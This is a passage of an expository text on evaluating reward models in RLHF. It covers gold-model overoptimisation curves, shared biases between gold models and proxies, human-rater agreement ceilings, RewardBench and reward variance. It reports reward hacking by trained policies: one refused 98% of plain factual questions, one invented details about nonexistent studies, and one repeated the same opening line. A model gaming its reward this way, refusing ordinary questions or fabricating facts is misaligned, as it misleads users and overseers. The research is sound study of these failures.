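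An experiment like this can show that an algorithm fails even when its assumptions are true, but not that the assumptions are true of people. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, regret described real people's choices better than total reward did. *SP3O* (2026) accepts their criticism of total reward but objects that regret requires a person to know how everything in the environment works. The paper assumes instead that raters can predict how the policy they are watching would continue. A program can generate answers by any of these three rules, and the learning method based on that rule has an advantage on the resulting data, so data from real people is needed to choose between them.

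Researchers sometimes try to get people to judge the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. The 2017 contractors had instructions to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which asks them to judge by total reward and ignore what would have happened next. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that deliberately do this by training people in a preference model or changing the question they are asked. If this works, the learner's assumption about how people choose becomes more accurate. But the choices of raters trained to apply a rule are less useful as evidence of what people would have chosen without it.

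The human trial by Cao and colleagues has a similar limitation. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a window, and the new method learned faster from them than PEBBLE did. The screen displayed each clip's total reward above the video as a "soft reference". The volunteers didn't have to follow it, but the trial can't show how they would have chosen without seeing the number that the method was supposed to recover. Cao and colleagues also tested their policies on a physical robot arm, where the new method succeeded in 95% of attempts to pick up a block and move it to a target, while PEBBLE never did. The labels for those policies came from the programmed reward rather than from people, so this result is about moving from a simulator to a real robot.

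*PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated and real raters in chatbot conversations. It matched 1,855 sets of rankings from 497 people with rankings from simulated users. When pooled over everyone, the real and simulated rankings agreed almost perfectly on how the chatbots compared, with a correlation of 0.99. For individuals, the simulated rankings predicted a person's choices better than chance, but less well than the person's own repeated judgements did. Simulated users could therefore help a developer find out which of several chatbots the public prefers on average, but they would be a poor substitute for people when the reward model is supposed to learn what one particular person wants, or when the average hides a disagreement.

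## Language-model experiments in which a reward model plays the truth

Researchers who study chatbots have no game score to hide from the learner. Having people judge the answers instead would take a great many judgements, because researchers need to track how quality changes over a training run for each reward model they test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these judgements by treating one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" reward model takes the place of people in both labelling the comparisons and scoring the trained policy.

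### How the experiment works

The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model scored them. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons by always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies' training data included the choices but not the gold scores.

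The researchers then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and they used one standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

### The overoptimisation curves

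Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline.

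For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's possible answers that have a lower proxy score than a given answer. For best-of-n to pick that answer, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, so selection makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. With $n = 16$, the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the formula, assuming that no two draws tie. In general, the formula is an upper limit, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) state in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

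Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (these numbers are invented). The gold score is then $d(1 - 0.2d)$:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve's slope is $1 - 0.4d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2.5$. The score therefore peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, where it is 1.25. Sixteen draws achieve 79% of that gain. After the peak, the score declines slowly and would not return to zero until about 200 billion draws.

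Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A KL limit of 6 nats could therefore be about right for best-of-n but much too strict for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

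Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ coefficients, and the change was smooth enough to predict a proxy's peak gold score from its size. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

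Random error in the proxy would explain a gold score that rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not one that falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the policy producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

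### What later experiments changed

Researchers have since used gold models to extend the curves and to test remedies, such as ensembles of reward models. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They did not run this experiment, and they assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

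*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 or 160 million. After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original policy. After four rounds, they stayed positive if each round restarted from the original policy. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, roughly as logarithmic growth would, and some overoptimisation remained. Policies that started from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover.

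Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a formula for the effect of more data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. They also prove a limit for a simplified case, where the answers' gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

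$$\text{gain in gold score} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More comparisons can raise it, but slowly. If $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data's part of the limit by only 37%. The experiments don't establish the exact formula, since a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers the starting policy had already generated, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

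Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The quantity $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\right)$ acts as an implicit reward, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two similar methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve. *Mitigating Reward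 Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found a similar decline with a gold reward model as the judge, starting after 30% to 40% of the data.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes, but the fall doesn't always appear. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small proxies and scored them with the average of two gold models. The gold score levelled off and barely declined, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had left that penalty out of most of their runs. Even with the penalty, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score by the end of training.

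The gold score stayed flat even though the policies' behaviour changed greatly. Llama policies trained on a Llama-based proxy left 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained on a Qwen-based proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The prompts used for the gold score rarely included such questions, so Wang and colleagues found these problems only by testing for them separately.

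### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

A proxy trained on the gold model's labels also learns the gold model's mistakes. If the gold model overrates confident answers, its labels favour confidence, the proxy rewards it, and the gold model then scores the confident policy too highly. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They measure the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

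Suppose that each score is a sum of parts:

$$\text{gold} = \text{truth} + \text{shared bias}, \qquad \text{proxy} = \text{truth} + \text{shared bias} + \text{private error}$$

The gap between proxy and gold equals the private error. The shared bias cancels out, so the experiment cannot reveal it, however large it is.

To see how this can affect the curves, suppose a policy's average truth is $d - 0.3d^2$, its shared bias is $0.25d^2$ and its private error is $0.05d^2$. (These numbers are also invented.) The bias is small near the starting policy and grows as the policy moves away.

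| d | Truth | Shared bias | Gold score | Private error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 3.00 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

At $d = 4$, the policy is worse than when it started. The researchers see only the gold and proxy scores, so they would conclude that training has worked well and that the proxy score is a little too high.

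The gold model can also err in the other direction. Its scores for a heavily optimised policy are extrapolations, just as a proxy's are. If it scores good but unfamiliar answers too low, the gold curve will fall while the true reward is still rising.

Shared biases are plausible because gold models and proxies often have the same origins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour systematically different values from those built on Gemma, even after controlling for the preference data. Wang and colleagues found that proxies scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to the gold score, although optimisation did not widen this advantage.

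*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how a common origin for the gold model and the reward models can cast doubt on a result. The reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes in a test set. In seven of eight matched comparisons, it rated policies trained with the immediate judges above those trained with the reasoning judges. But the gold model also answers immediately, and every model in the experiment belongs to the Qwen family, so it may share the immediate judges' preferences. A larger Qwen model chose the immediate judges' side in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, close to the 40 expected by chance.

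In one of these runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. The proxy and the gold model both judged two stories for a single prompt at a time, so neither could detect repetition across prompts. Someone who read the whole collection might have rated the stories much lower.

Scoring with a different reward model can reveal only errors that the new model doesn't share. Lambert describes a version without a gold model, in which researchers split the human comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, optimise a language model against one and score it with the other. This detects errors that come from one half's comparisons, but not biases that the raters share.

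Wang and colleagues built their gold models on Qwen and Llama, like the proxies, so they also checked the gold scores against judges from the unrelated Gemma family. The Gemma judges agreed with the gold score on 85% to 86% of test pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. This is good evidence against a large bias specific to Qwen or Llama, but not against a bias shared by all three families.

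### What survives, and the evidence from people

A gold model can compare two policies correctly despite its bias if the shared bias changes both gold scores by the same amount, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Gold models are usually defended on this ground, since researchers mostly use them to compare methods. The assumption of equal bias is reasonable for two proxies of different sizes at the same KL divergence, if the resulting policies write similar answers. It fails when one policy has exploited the bias more than the other. In the table above, the policy at $d = 3$ has a higher gold score than the one at $d = 2$ but a lower true reward.

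The gold score's curve may also have the same general shape as the true reward's. In the invented example, both rise and then fall, and both follow the best-of-n formula. But the true reward peaks at $d = 1.67$, or 2.8 nats, and the gold score at $d = 10$, or 100 nats. A developer could learn from such an experiment that too much optimisation does harm, but not when to stop optimising.

Human ratings offer some support for the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for a small KL divergence,

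$$\text{gain in human rating} \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

This is the best-of-n formula with $A$ for $\alpha$ and $-B$ for $\beta$. $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between the proxy score and the human rating, times the standard deviation of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 at 0.1 nats. Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from some of the items in sets of human-rated summaries, translations and stories. The formula predicted the gains on the remaining items better than the first term alone. But they tested it only up to 0.1 nats, and picking the better of two answers already reaches 0.19 nats, so the results don't show where human ratings would start to fall.

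*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from people about much stronger optimisation. It replaces human raters with 13 simulated annotators, made by giving commercial language models varied instructions. When these annotators label training data, a program flips 25% of their choices to imitate human inconsistency. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did.

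Dubois and colleagues ran several training methods twice, once with simulated annotators doing the labelling and judging and once with crowdworkers doing both. They measured each policy's win rate, the share of its answers that the judges preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
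| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-n answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when they included some ready-made models such as ChatGPT. Among the six systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. This supports using simulated judges to choose between methods, at least when the differences are this large.

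When crowdworkers both labelled and judged the outputs, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, so overoptimisation also occurs without a gold model. The 13 simulated annotators reproduced the fall, but a single GPT-4 annotator did not. With GPT-4, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicted the crowdworkers' judgements. Dubois and colleagues suspect that noise explains the difference, because GPT-4's choices were far more consistent than people's and so produced a better reward model. Noise can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues found it with noise-free labels, although most of their proxies were much smaller than the gold model.

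The crowdworkers could share biases as well. The same pool labelled the training data and judged the results, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Picking the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. If users didn't want the extra length, part of the measured improvement would reflect a shared bias, and the agreement between crowdworkers and simulation would not reveal it.

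A reliable ranking of methods also doesn't mean that the policies trained in simulation are good. In comparisons judged by crowdworkers, the policy trained by reinforcement learning on the 13 annotators' labels won 43% of the time, slightly less than the starting policy's 44%. A policy trained the same way on the crowdworkers' own choices won 55%.

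## Tests on held-out human comparisons

A developer can set aside some of the collected comparisons, train the reward model on the rest, and measure how often the model scores the chosen answer higher in the held-out pairs. This held-out accuracy is the most common check on a reward model. It requires no reference reward, and random guessing would score 50%.

The result depends on how the developer splits the data. When a contractor ranks several answers at once, all the comparisons from that ranking should go in the same set, either training or test, because a model trained on A beating B and B beating C can predict that A beats C. Ouyang and colleagues also split their prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets.

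"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors. The contractors were divided into five groups, and models were trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, with each group left out in turn. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so about three percentage points of the accuracy were specific to the people who supplied the training data.

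### The ceiling set by disagreement

A score of 72.4% is better than it sounds, because no model can agree with every rater when the raters disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and in an earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed 73% of the time. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% agreement on pairs of chatbot answers, but from only 119 examples.

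It is tempting to conclude that about 73% is the best possible score. The ceiling can be higher, because a reward model doesn't have to imitate one rater's slips and quirks. It can always favour the answer that most raters would choose. Let $q$ be the share of raters who would choose the more popular answer in a pair. Always favouring that answer matches a randomly chosen rater with probability $q$, while two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

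$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If every pair is equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that $q$ is 0.836, so the best possible accuracy is about 84%. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, which also comes to about 73%. The best model gets all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others right, so the best possible accuracy in this case is only about 73%.

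These two cases are the extremes. Let $d = 2q - 1$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% means the average of $d^2$ is 0.452. The average of $d$ is then between 0.452 and its square root, 0.672, so the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. InstructGPT's reward model may have learned everything it could from its raters' choices, or its accuracy may have been as much as 11 points below the ceiling.

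Narrowing the range takes at least four labels per pair. A third label does not help because the chance that two raters agree, $1 - 2q(1-q)$, and the chance that three all agree, $1 - 3q(1-q)$, both depend on the average of $q(1-q)$ over pairs. Four raters would split two against two on 11% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 21% if some were unanimous and the rest were coin flips. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each of 1,752 pairs, which took some 350 hours at about three minutes a label.

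The calculation assumes that raters come from one pool and choose independently. It also treats differences in taste as noise, so a model at the ceiling always predicts the majority's choice, however strongly the minority prefers the other response. Accuracy above the ceiling would suggest that test comparisons have leaked into the training data.

### Benchmarks built from clearer pairs

Published benchmarks largely avoid the ceiling by using pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The most widely used is RewardBench, from 2024. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In a coding pair, for example, one program works and the other has a bug.

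*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from chatbot users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In most categories, a reward model has to rate one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows how the researchers decided which answer was right, and the scores of the highest-ranked model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

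| Category | What makes an answer right | How the researchers decided | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | It contains no false statements | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | It helps or refuses as appropriate | A language model applied rubrics, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
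| Focus | It answers the question asked | They had wrong answers written to an altered question | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is one of several correct answers | They wrote the questions themselves | 81.2 |

Unlike ordinary accuracy, the last category tests how a reward model scores the answers when several are correct, as when a chatbot is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training would push the chatbot towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

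The top model averaged 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, averaged 79.5. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The format could account for most of that drop, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, picks the right answer out of four only $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the time. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

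Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided using ordinary human preferences as labels in any of these categories, because people's preferences are subjective. A high score shows that a reward model gives higher rewards to answers that are better by an agreed standard, but not that its rewards match the preferences of a developer's raters or users.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on both kinds of label. They split RewardBench 2 into pairs and left out the Ties category, which makes the benchmark much easier. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, ranked 92% to 93% of these pairs correctly. On a benchmark of human preferences, every model scored between 60% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro got 92.0% of the constructed pairs right but only 62.7% of the human ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.8% of the human pairs right. Disagreement among people probably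 explains much of the gap, but measuring how much would require repeated labels for the same pairs.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy is useful to a developer if more accurate reward models produce better policies. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the top reward models of 2024, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF.

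Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question with reward models standing in for the truth. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy and then how much of the possible improvement a policy gained from it:

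$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is a policy's average score from the model acting as the truth. The three policies are one optimised against the proxy, one optimised against the truth, and the starting policy. If the starting policy scores 0, the policy optimised against the truth scores 2, and the policy optimised against the proxy scores 1.5, the share is 1.5/2, or 75%.

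The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). It would be 1 if the more accurate proxy always gave the better policy. Wen and colleagues also checked how the most accurate proxy's policy ranked each time. One divided by its rank averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came second would have scored 0.50.

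All ten models started from the same language model and differed only in their random labelling errors. Real reward models also differ in their starting models, data and biases, so a developer choosing between them can't expect the same correlations.

Scoring five test answers for each prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Using answers from the policy about to be trained gave no consistent improvement. The quality of the answers mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer were the most informative for best-of-n. For PPO, the most informative pairs were an excellent and a middling answer. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO moves the policy further, towards answers that would have ranked near the top at the start. A developer who plans to use PPO should therefore hold out comparisons between good answers, where raters probably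 disagree most.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would reveal if a proxy's errors were independent random noise, which slows the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. If rewards and errors are normally distributed and $s$ is the fraction of any gain in proxy score that is real, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

At an accuracy of 75%, half of the gain would be real, and at 90%, about nine-tenths would be. In the experiment, the reference score barely fell for some proxies under best-of-n sampling, but clearly fell for others with similar accuracy as optimisation continued. The errors of the proxies with the clear decline were not just noise, and this could not be detected from their accuracy.

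Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models, some public and some their own, each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The average quality of a model's chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with DPO. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts from those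 used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using the model itself.

For each PPO run, they reported the best checkpoint among several saved versions of the policy, which would hide any decline later in the run. The flat results therefore show that many reward models can lead to a good policy at some point during training, if the developer can tell when to stop.

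Best-of-n is easier to predict than reinforcement learning because it uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average, and less likely if it is below. In a simple policy that stores a separate number $\theta_y$ for each answer, where a larger number means a higher probability, one training step changes that number by

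$$\Delta\theta_y = \eta\,\pi(y)\left[\hat{r}(y) - \bar{r}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar{r}$ is the average learned reward of the policy's answers. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of rewards with the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's answers to a prompt.

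Suppose a chatbot gives a good, a fair or a poor answer with equal probability, and almost never writes gibberish.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Gibberish | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly. Q puts the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%. The chatbot's average true reward starts at 0.600, and one training step with $\eta = 3$ raises it to 0.605 under P and 0.690 under Q. The reward variance is about 0.0003 for P and 0.12 for Q. Among the three answers the chatbot actually gives, P's rewards are 0.02 apart while the true rewards are 0.4 apart, so training on P takes about 20 times as long as training on the true reward.

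Multiplying P's rewards by 20 would fix this. But P already uses the whole range from 0 to 1, so a developer who compared the two models on a wide mix of answers, including gibberish, would see no reason to rescale it. The problem appears only in the scores of answers that this chatbot is likely to give, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Q's advantage depends on its ranking the good answer first, because the chatbot would have got worse just as quickly if Q had reversed the order.

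Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. For simple policies like the one above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily many times longer than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

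They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. Some of the reward models had learned from comparisons of the language model's own answers, and others from comparisons of other models' answers. For an extreme case, the researchers moved ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of the models, with all rewards on a common scale.

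| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Early in training, training on one of the proxies raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did.

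The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, since they come from six reward models, including the squeezed one, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to train against. With more training, the score under an inaccurate proxy levelled off sooner and could fall. The average of accuracy and variance gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. In another experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and ArmoRM's score did not rise to match.

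Measuring reward variance requires no reference reward. A developer can draw answers from the starting policy, score them with the reward model and see how widely the scores spread. A narrow spread suggests that training will be slow, but a wide one may only mean that the reward model gives very different scores to answers it ranks incorrectly.

### Counting only the errors that matter

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many mistakes have no effect on training. Suppose the policy's answers receive an average reward of 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.2 to a better answer and 0.3 to a worse one. The model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but training makes both rarer because both score below the average.

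Some errors in the reward even help training. In one simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on these rewards moved nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer, and progress stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy learned to give the best answer without stalling.

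Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than plain accuracy did. Choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy also usually gave better results than choosing one by plain accuracy. But the correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

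A reward model that scores all the test answers below the policy's average has a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, even if it ranks every pair in the wrong order. The test answers therefore need to resemble what the policy writes.

Lai and colleagues study the reasons behind the choices of generative reward models, which are language models that write out an argument before naming the better answer. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better reply offers comfort, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model correctly picks the comforting reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on the model's choices could therefore learn to write bullet points.

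The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in accuracy by at most one point on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons with written explanations, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had faulty reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues then scored reward models by how often both the choice and the reason were right. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy. The result comes from only a handful of reward models, two of which the authors had trained to do well on this kind of test. The models' label accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, so they differed too little to be of much use in predicting policy quality.

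The score also depends heavily on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote the reference reasons, usually after being told which answer was better, and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of faulty reasons when it was tested, as one would expect if it recognised its own way of arguing. However, the authors checked its judgements against people's.

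### Matching the benchmark to the use

A benchmark may also predict poorly because it tests the wrong subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. Language models wrote the right answers using suitable cultural references and the wrong answers using mismatched ones. The best reward model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, and questions about values were the hardest.

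Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural questions. The benchmark score explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, while the score on a translated version of the original RewardBench explained less than 10%. The translated questions still test general ability, so this is good evidence for testing a reward model on the kind of task it will be used for.

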